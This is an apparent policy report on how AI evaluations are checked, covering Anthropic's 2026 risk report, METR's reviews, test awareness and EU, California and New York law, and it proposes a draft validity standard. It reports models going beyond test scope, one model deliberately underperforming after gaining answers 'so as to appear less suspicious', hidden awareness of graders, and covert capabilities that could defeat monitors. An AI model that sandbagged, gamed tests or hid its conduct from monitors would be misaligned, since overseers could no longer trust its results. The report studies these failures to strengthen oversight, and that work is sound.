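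According to OpenAI, the UK government's AISI reported on August 3 that models from two companies had gone beyond the permitted scope of a test. Two of the 19 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Even when an outside body runs a test, the conditions may differ from those described.

Testers can fix this part of the problem with fairly ordinary checks. Before anyone relies on a score, they can compare each run's network records with the intended setup and confirm that the exercise can be solved within that setup. If either check fails, they should discard the run as a measurement of ability and investigate what the model did.

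## A developer's risk report and its outside review

Anthropic combines test results with other evidence in periodic reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. In October, METR published a review of the section on misalignment, the danger that a model deliberately acts in ways its developer would object to. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm.

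### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger one called Model 2. Anthropic used both heavily for its own coding and data generation and had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model that never leaves the company can still be dangerous. Anthropic considers eight ways it might cause harm, such as sabotaging safety research or planting flaws in code that help a later model misbehave.

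It divides misalignment into three kinds and treats the expected harm from each as a product:

expected harm = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that a model has that kind of misalignment, *h* is the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and *u* is the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. Anthropic makes these claims about the three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | How serious is it? | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
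|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in a broad range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Most of these claims depend on an earlier claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If models cannot hide what they are doing, Anthropic's failure to find a serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

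The invented figures below, for the second kind of misalignment, show how much can depend on it.

| | Model cannot hide misconduct | Model can |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is misaligned (*p*) | 1% | 5% |
| Harm if nobody intervenes (*h*) | 100 | 100 |
| Share of harm not prevented (*u*) | 50% | 90% |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A model that can hide its misconduct is more likely to have passed the tests while misaligned, and it is also harder to stop. Wrongly assuming that a model lacks this ability therefore understates two of the three factors. Even a 10 percent chance that the model can hide misconduct accounts for half the expected harm, since 0.1 × 4.5 equals 0.9 × 0.5.

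In its February report, Anthropic began the corresponding argument with its prior expectations, including its experience with earlier models. By August, it began with covert capabilities instead. It also raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz, who leaned toward "medium", doubted that these terms are strictly defined. If they aren't, nobody can say what evidence would have raised the rating another step.

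### What METR concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For an earlier review of a March report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

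Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgments are compatible because they concern different questions. As in the Cambridge biology trial, the best estimate was reassuring, but the evidence could not rule out something worse.

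Mowshowitz similarly agreed that a catastrophe was unlikely in the near term, but he became slightly less confident of this after reading the report because he had expected stronger arguments. He rejected the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment. He reasoned that if a model had misbehaved in many situations without anyone noticing, Anthropic's defenses would already have failed. That seems right, and the report's argument therefore depends more on such misalignment being absent or the model being too weak to act on it.

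The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favorable an impression of the monitoring, with no way to correct it.

Anthropic has a reasonable general defense of such omissions. In its October announcement about outside evaluators, it said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. But omissions that all favor the company bias the public case as well as shortening it. Banks biased their override rates in the same way when they left out loan officers' borderline decisions. METR was at least able to tell the public which way the missing evidence pointed, and Anthropic did not use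 its right to veto or redact the review.

### How much the capability tests have to bear

If METR is right, these models were safe in July mainly because their capabilities were limited. Stronger models will be less safe unless alignment or safeguards improve enough to compensate. Relying on limited capabilities also requires measuring them, and developers are running out of tests that can do so.

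Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR could not establish a bound. METR still believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success, and because its results fit the trend from earlier models. These reasons are sensible, but they reflect expert judgment rather than failure on a test.

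Anthropic met the same difficulty when it assessed whether AI could automate research and development. By February, its models had done so well on most of its autonomy tests that those tests could no longer show the limits of the models' abilities, and its conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Like the supervisors at Albemarle's paper mill, the employees gave opinions and worked for the company that needed the answer.

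In August Anthropic added a test called CoBench, which asks models to find the root causes of problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Having a number is an improvement because outsiders can see how close a model has come. But Anthropic cannot check that number the way a lender can check its cutoff against the records of people who defaulted, because no model has yet replaced Anthropic's researchers.

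### When a model can recognize the test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. That assumption may fail if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability called test awareness. A misaligned model might behave well because it expects to be watched, or it might deliberately underperform, known as "sandbagging", so that its developer underestimates its capabilities. In its March review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about test awareness, arguing that it might weaken the company's alignment assessment.

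Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Overview*, a third party's summary of the card, the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from a behavioral audit. By examining the model's internal activity, researchers also found cases in which it was aware of a grader but wrote nothing about the grader. In one apparent case of deliberate underperformance, the model had gained access to answers it should not have used, and it submitted a less accurate result than it could have, "so as to appear less suspicious".

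The 29 percent figure does not mean that the model recognized that share of tests, let alone that it behaved differently in them. To find out whether awareness changes behavior, researchers have to vary what the model believes. Anthropic did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to pursue high scores. As Mowshowitz recounts, researchers gave the model coding problems with no honest solution. It cheated significantly less when they told it the exercise was an evaluation of cheating, and it often explained that the evaluators wanted restraint. Before that training, telling the model this made no significant difference. The experiment shows that a model can learn to behave better for an evaluator, but not how often ordinary training has this effect.

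Running more tests doesn't solve the problem of a model recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent tests without misconduct. If it acts in all of them as it would in real use, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its misconduct rate is 0.3 percent. If it recognizes a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, the bound becomes 0.3 percent divided by (1 − *a*).

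| Share of tests the model recognizes | Upper bound on misconduct in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 29% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| All | No bound |

This is a worst case, because a well-meaning model would behave the same either way. But a developer cannot assume its model is well-meaning when that is what the assessment is meant to establish. Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that test awareness would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerous, which is what the assessment has to detect.

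Loan applicants can game a test too. On the invented scorecard described earlier, a renter who is new to a job, has one bank account and has paid on time gets 100 points, ten short of the cutoff. Opening a savings account adds 15. If many people do this, the lender will no longer be able to use savings accounts to tell good borrowers from bad ones, and it will see more defaults among people who have one. It can then give fewer points for having one. In the meantime, it can check applicants' claims against pay slips and credit reports, and most applicants built up their payment records without thinking about this particular lender.

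Deliberate failure is harder to catch than this sort of exaggeration, just as it is easier to fail a driving test on purpose than to pass one without being able to drive. A lender also learns from many small losses, because applicants game the scorecard separately and for their own reasons. Copies of a model share its tendencies, so if one hides an ability, the rest may too. The first clear evidence could then be the harm the test was meant to prevent.

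Testers have an advantage over lenders because they can examine a model's internals, which is how they found Mythos Preview's unspoken awareness. They can also train a model directly on a task, which rewards it for showing what it can do.

The difficulty is greatest for Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. Its evidence is that models do badly when asked to reason or act without leaving signs that a monitor could notice. A model that was good at this could also do badly on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and more test awareness, than it believes. The evidence still has some value, because models would probably hide things clumsily before they could do it well, which would give testers a chance to notice. The evidence is weaker if abilities jump suddenly between models, which Anthropic also lists as a possibility.

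### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who sees only a developer's report can judge its reasoning but is unlikely to find what it leaves out. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, as some supervisors do at banks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access".

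METR's six-person team has Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team has nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

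In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's October review | METR's six staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal risk report only | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed scope for each assessor |
| Right to publish | Subject to Anthropic's veto | No veto | Assessors publish independently |
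| Company's control over content | Could redact any part | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, so it is fair to test these arrangements against bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge. This means critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to force changes.

The outside reviewers do well on competence. METR has tested models from several developers, and Anthropic requires its evaluators to understand how evaluations go wrong. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in the EconoTimes report that repeatable tests matter as well as access and expertise. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without seeing what it was based on, as the first results of METR's greater access illustrate.

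On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from its spring pilot with four companies, stated that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what it noted in the text. The October reviewers saw little evidence but published their review without redactions, so readers of the November assessment had to take more on trust even though METR had seen far more.

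Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but this leaves out personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

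The 2011 bank guidance proposed judging independence partly by results, and METR's results are fairly good. It published its unfavorable opinion of the August report while Anthropic still had a veto. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. A reviewer under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish that disagreement, but readers cannot tell what a reviewer with fewer ties to the industry might have added.

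The arrangements' greatest weakness is METR's lack of independent authority. Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms, objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Unlike a bank examiner, who has access by law, METR depends on the company it is examining for access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

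METR can still pressure Anthropic by publishing its reviews, but this works better if it publishes soon. Its two reviews covered the models of July 15 and appeared 97 and 113 days later. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI's right to request delays could make the same problem worse.

Outside review has already had one practical effect, as Anthropic found the transcripts of its fourth break-in while gathering material to share with METR. A bank preparing for an examiner can find its own mistakes in the same way. But when METR finds faults, it cannot require Anthropic to correct them, or even to answer its objections before releasing another model. OpenAI's own dissent reports have more force in this respect, since the training team has to answer them.

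## What AI law already asks of evaluations

METR can publish its objections to Anthropic's evidence, but only a law could make Anthropic answer them. The European Union already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and most of the leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that describes a rigorous evaluation. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. A similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

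The most detailed statistical advice comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and is voluntary. STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard, lists what developers should disclose about tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities.

| | Requires an evaluation? | Defines a valid one? | Who checks? | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Only as "state of the art" | The European Commission's AI Office | Corrective measures; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
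| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign | Yes, in general terms | AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | Developer must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through the developer's own framework | No | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Indirectly, as in California | No | A new state office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
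| NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3 | No | They describe good methods but set no pass mark | Nobody | None |
| STREAM | No | No; it covers reporting | Any reader | None |

### The duty in the AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify a protocol, a sample size or an acceptable error. It leaves these to experts, as Regulation B does with its "accepted statistical principles".

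Regulation B could rely on an established profession, but Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that no standards yet existed to promote the quality of evaluations like those the Act requires. Three of the four criteria they proposed (internal validity, external validity and reproducibility) are now in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

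Signing the Code is voluntary but has advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. Other developers must show compliance with the Act in some other way, and they may face more requests for information and access to their models. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it offers much weaker protection than the complete defense HUD offered companies in 2019.

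The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, is not on the list. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a developer signs.

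A formal European standard may eventually replace the Code. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which sets out the general duties of model developers, a developer that complies with such a standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Article 55 has a parallel provision. The standard's content will matter a great deal, because regulators would have to overcome that presumption.

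### How the Code defines rigor

The Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in the evaluations that support a decision to release a model. It defines this as a combination of three qualities:

- Internal validity: the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, without flaws in method that could undermine them.
- External validity: the results are a good enough guide to the model's behavior outside the test.
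- Reproducibility: other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

The Code gives examples of how to show internal validity that are more specific than anything in Regulation B. They include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test's answers were not in the training data. But these are only examples, and the Code sets no minimum for any of them. A developer that reported the Cambridge biology trial's 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds would have done what the Code suggests, whether or not 36 percent is enough.

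The guidance on external validity is weaker still, because it lets a developer show it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. UK AISI and CAISI did this for Kimi K3 when they disclosed that their simulated network had no defenders. The disclosure helps readers interpret the score, but someone still has to test the model against defenders or find other evidence that defenders make little difference.

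The Code is stricter about elicitation. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must minimize the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. If a criminal group could afford a billion tokens per attempt, a test limited to 100 million would be hard to defend. Testers also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, so a developer following this rule would investigate an unexpected score of zero.

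Testers also need time. Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That may be enough for an existing set of automated tasks, but the participants in Cambridge needed eight weeks in the laboratory.

Developers' publications give some idea of how well they were meeting the Code's requirements before enforcement began. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight developers with those requirements. The practices included flexible token limits in cyber tests and several attempts per question in some biology tests. Such a comparison can show that a company reported a method, but not that the method drew out the model's full ability.

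### Who evaluates, and when they can be left out

Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well as test the model themselves. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The Code also calls for suitable policies on conflicts of interest, but it does not specify whether the friendships and shared workplaces that worried Gyges would count as conflicts.

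Once a model is on the market, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer generally cannot delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This limit is firmer than those Anthropic and OpenAI announced for their voluntary arrangements with assessors.

The requirement for outside testing before release has two exceptions. One lets a developer go ahead without the testing if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, fails to find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is sensible in a field with few evaluators, but it gives a developer that dislikes outside review a reason to make the job unattractive to evaluators.

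The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. Small tests make this condition too easy to meet, because two models can get the same score even if one is considerably more dangerous. The Code tells developers to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. Developers who follow this instruction will need larger tests or a new model that scores well below the old one.

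### What the AI Office gets to see

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, describe how the signatory ran and scored the tests, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's reasons would no longer hold. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires. Examples like those Anthropic withheld from the public version of its August risk report would therefore be harder to keep from the regulator.

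The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office check for faults that would not show in a summary. Five samples would include a faulty run 67 percent of the time if the fault affected one run in five, but only 23 percent of the time if it affected one in 20. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may see no reason to if the first five look normal. Five random transcripts would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's break-ins, which involved seven runs among many thousands.

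The rules for repeating the assessment are better than Regulation B's, which set no interval. A developer must generally update the report for its most capable models on the market every six months. It must also update the report when a model gains new tools or more computing power, or when new developments undermine the external validity of its tests. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

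The Code is less clear about the consequences of a bad test. A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, but it writes the criteria and makes that judgment itself. The risk levels it defines must be measurable, and its safety margin must be "appropriate". If a test later proves invalid, the signatory must update its report within a reasonable time, but it has to restrict or withdraw the model only if it then judges the risk unacceptable. By contrast, a creditor whose scorecard fails validation immediately loses the right to use age as a factor in it.

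### The AI Office's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but not its rules for general-purpose models.

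On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins during their cyber tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

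The investigation may show whether the Act covers testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the AI Office could examine the test results a developer submits at release but might have no power over dangerous conduct during the tests. The Code still commits its signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's development.

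The AI Office will also need enough experts to judge what it receives. A 60-member scientific panel supports its work, and the office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But a report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Because the Code's evaluation standard is so general, it depends heavily on experts to decide whether a sample was "large enough".

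### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and relies mainly on public disclosure. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes three of its main duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Any developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The last duty could cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

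The transparency reports must cover the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins. The framework must explain how the developer approaches national and international standards, but the law does not require adopting any particular standard and sets no test of validity.

Suppose a developer's framework tests a model on ten cyber tasks, with one attempt at each, and treats ten failures as proof that the model is safe. The developer could follow this framework exactly, even though ten failures don't prove that the model is safe. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General might be able to challenge the developer's claim to have proved safety. The developer could respond that it made the statement in good faith and that it was reasonable at the time.

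A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company that narrowed a capability threshold, as Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of doing, would have to explain the change but would not need permission. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it could miss an equally capable model trained with less computing power.

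The Attorney General enforces SB 53 but has no examiners inside the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people who know that a published test result is misleading. Even if one comes forward, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

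The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which neither New York nor California now requires. It would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of the text with provisions modeled on California's. The new law adds an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could develop some of the expertise that bank examiners have, but the law does not define what counts as a valid evaluation.

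A federal law could still replace both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national version of SB 53, it would extend California's reporting duties to the whole country without adding the missing test of validity.

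### What the voluntary documents add

NIST has addressed the statistics in more detail than any of these laws. Its AI 800-2, published as a draft in January 2026, covers automated benchmarking, from choosing a test to analyzing and reporting the results. AI 800-3, published in February, covers what readers can infer from a benchmark score about performance on other tasks.

It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions that the benchmark represents. Repeating the same questions improves the estimate of the first much more than the estimate of the second. In this invented case, a model succeeds 30 percent of the time on average, and some tasks are much harder for it than others. The margins are for 95 percent confidence.

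| Attempts at each of 50 tasks | Margin of error for these 50 tasks | Margin of error for all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8 points | ±13 points |
| 20 | ±2 points | ±10 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±10 points |

The margins come from the formulas

1.96 × √[*w*/(*nk*)] and 1.96 × √[*b*/*n* + *w*/(*nk*)]

where *n* is the number of tasks and *k* the number of attempts at each. The variation between attempts at the same task is *w* (0.09 here), and the variation in difficulty between tasks is *b* (0.12). More attempts shrink only the terms with *k* in them. An inability argument is about the attacks people might try, so it needs the larger margin, and a developer that reports only the smaller one will seem more certain than it should.

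AI 800-3 also describes statistical models that estimate an AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the probability of success *p* depends on the difference between them:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = ability − difficulty

This makes better use of the data, because results from several AI models help show which questions are hard. But when a model fails every question, the case that matters for an inability argument, the usual fitting procedure gives no finite estimate of its ability, because a lower ability always fits the failures better. The analyst then has to add an assumption about plausible abilities or use an upper bound like those given earlier for Kimi K3.

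Other groups have covered some of what NIST leaves out. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes advice on human uplift studies, from design to documentation, organized around the Code's three qualities. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) addresses automated capability tests, both multiple-choice and open-ended, but not how to build them.

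STREAM, published in August 2025, recommends that developers disclose how a chemical or biological benchmark relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's performance, and how people did on the same questions. A report could include all of this and still describe a poor test, but a reader would have a fair chance of noticing.

STREAM's most useful request may be that developers state which results would have overturned their conclusions. Mowshowitz wanted to know the same about Mythos 5.2. STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, but the question applies equally to exercises with people, like the one Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.2.

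## A validity standard for evaluations, clause by clause

A developer that follows STREAM states which results would have overturned its conclusion. But if its test was too weak to produce such a result, none of the laws and codes described above automatically stops the developer from relying on the test. Regulation B does stop a lender from using age in a scorecard that has failed validation. A comparable rule for AI would have to work for evidence as different as a laboratory trial, a set of hacking exercises and a 186-page risk report.

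The evidence was harder to check the closer it came to the real decision. The Cambridge biology trial had random assignment and measured outcomes, but it was too small to settle even its narrow question. The cyber exercises were easy to repeat but left out the defenders an attacker would face. Anthropic's risk report addressed what people most want to know, whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, but it relied the most heavily of the three on judgment.

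### Proposals to borrow from banking

Several authors have suggested applying bank supervisors' methods to AI. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats model risk management as a general discipline that banks have developed furthest. The discipline applies wherever people delegate important decisions to models "whose errors the deploying institution, not the model, must bear". This condition fits a bank better than an AI developer, because people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer therefore has less reason than a bank to find its own mistakes.

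*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) sorts tests of generative models under two headings from the 2011 bank guidance, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the Basel III rules on bank capital. Those rules require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital, and Mehta similarly wants developers whose models improve faster to adopt stronger safeguards automatically. One of the proposed measures is total hours of adversarial testing, which is easy to count but doesn't measure the quality of the testing.

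In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes barring companies from activities such as training very large models unless they accept supervision. Officials could read internal documents, interview staff and delay releases. Wills concedes that they might become too deferential to the industry or use their discretion arbitrarily. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that AI lacks the widely agreed measures of risk that finance has, and concludes that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. A flexible supervisor would still need some idea of what counts as good evidence.

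Critics doubt that bank validation can cope with modern AI. An unnamed banker in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* said, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) says bank validation rested on an unwritten assumption: "Run the model twice, get the same answer twice." *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) adds that the 2011 guidance largely assumes a validated model will stay stable between reviews.

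The point about repeated answers is weaker than it sounds, because testers can measure rates over many attempts at a task. A scorecard always gives the same applicant the same total, but two applicants with that total may behave differently, so validators have always measured rates over many accounts. The point about stability is more serious, since a developer may change a model or its tools within weeks. GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, defended the principles of independent validation and effective challenge while accepting that they now apply to very different objects. The banker is right if validating means certifying a general-purpose model for every use. Regulation B never required that, because its standard applies to a scorecard used for one purpose by one creditor.

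### The draft

The draft standard below is original to this report, and no legislature or standards body has proposed it. It applies when a developer uses an evaluation to claim that a model is below a capability threshold. The evaluation is sound for that claim only if it meets the first five clauses.

1. The evaluation includes a comparison that could reveal the ability if it were there, and its tasks, participants and elicitation are a fair stand-in for the threat.
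2. Before testing, the developer recorded the decision the evaluation would serve, the threat and deployment it covered, and the results that would count against the claim.
3. The developer used accepted statistical methods. It fixed in advance a margin (the most ability or uplift it would tolerate) and an error rate (the greatest acceptable chance of clearing a model that is at or above the margin). The results rule out the margin at that error rate.
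4. The developer repeats the evaluation whenever a change in the model, its tools or the available elicitation could push the result past the margin, and at least every six months.
5. The evaluation covers the model and deployment in question. Results from another model or deployment count only if the developer has ruled out a difference large enough to matter.
6. An evaluation that fails any of these clauses counts as expert judgment. It may support stronger safeguards, but it may not by itself support the claim. If the failure comes to light later, the developer must reopen the decisions that relied on the evaluation.

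The first clause adapts Regulation B's comparison of good and bad customers. A human trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. In an automated test, the tester can give the same tasks to a stronger model or a skilled person to confirm that success is possible.

The second replaces the creditor's "legitimate business interests", and it matters in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research. The argument did not define severe harm, so they had to supply a definition, which included losses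 above $1 billion. It also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An evaluation adequate for the research teams might be far too weak for the whole company.

The statistical clause requires a result that an outsider can check, as credit law did until the Federal Reserve Board removed that requirement in 1985. However, it requires a non-inferiority margin instead of a significant difference. A developer that sets its own margin might choose a generous one, so a public body should set the margin for the most serious harms.

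The fourth clause is more specific than "periodically". According to the same reviewers, Google DeepMind assumed in its model card that if one model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would too. The reviewers objected that the company would be working to improve some of the abilities it had argued the model lacked. A change in use can matter as much as a change in the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks with more powerful tools or different users.

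The fifth clause is stricter than the own-data rule, which gives new lenders a grace period. Developers need a grace period much less because they can test their models before releasing them.

### What a failed evaluation can still do

Regulation B still allows a system that fails the standard, but classifies it as judgmental and restricts how the creditor may use age. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, however, any system, validated or not, may use an elderly applicant's age to favor that applicant, so a lender needs no statistical proof to treat a 70-year-old more generously because of age.

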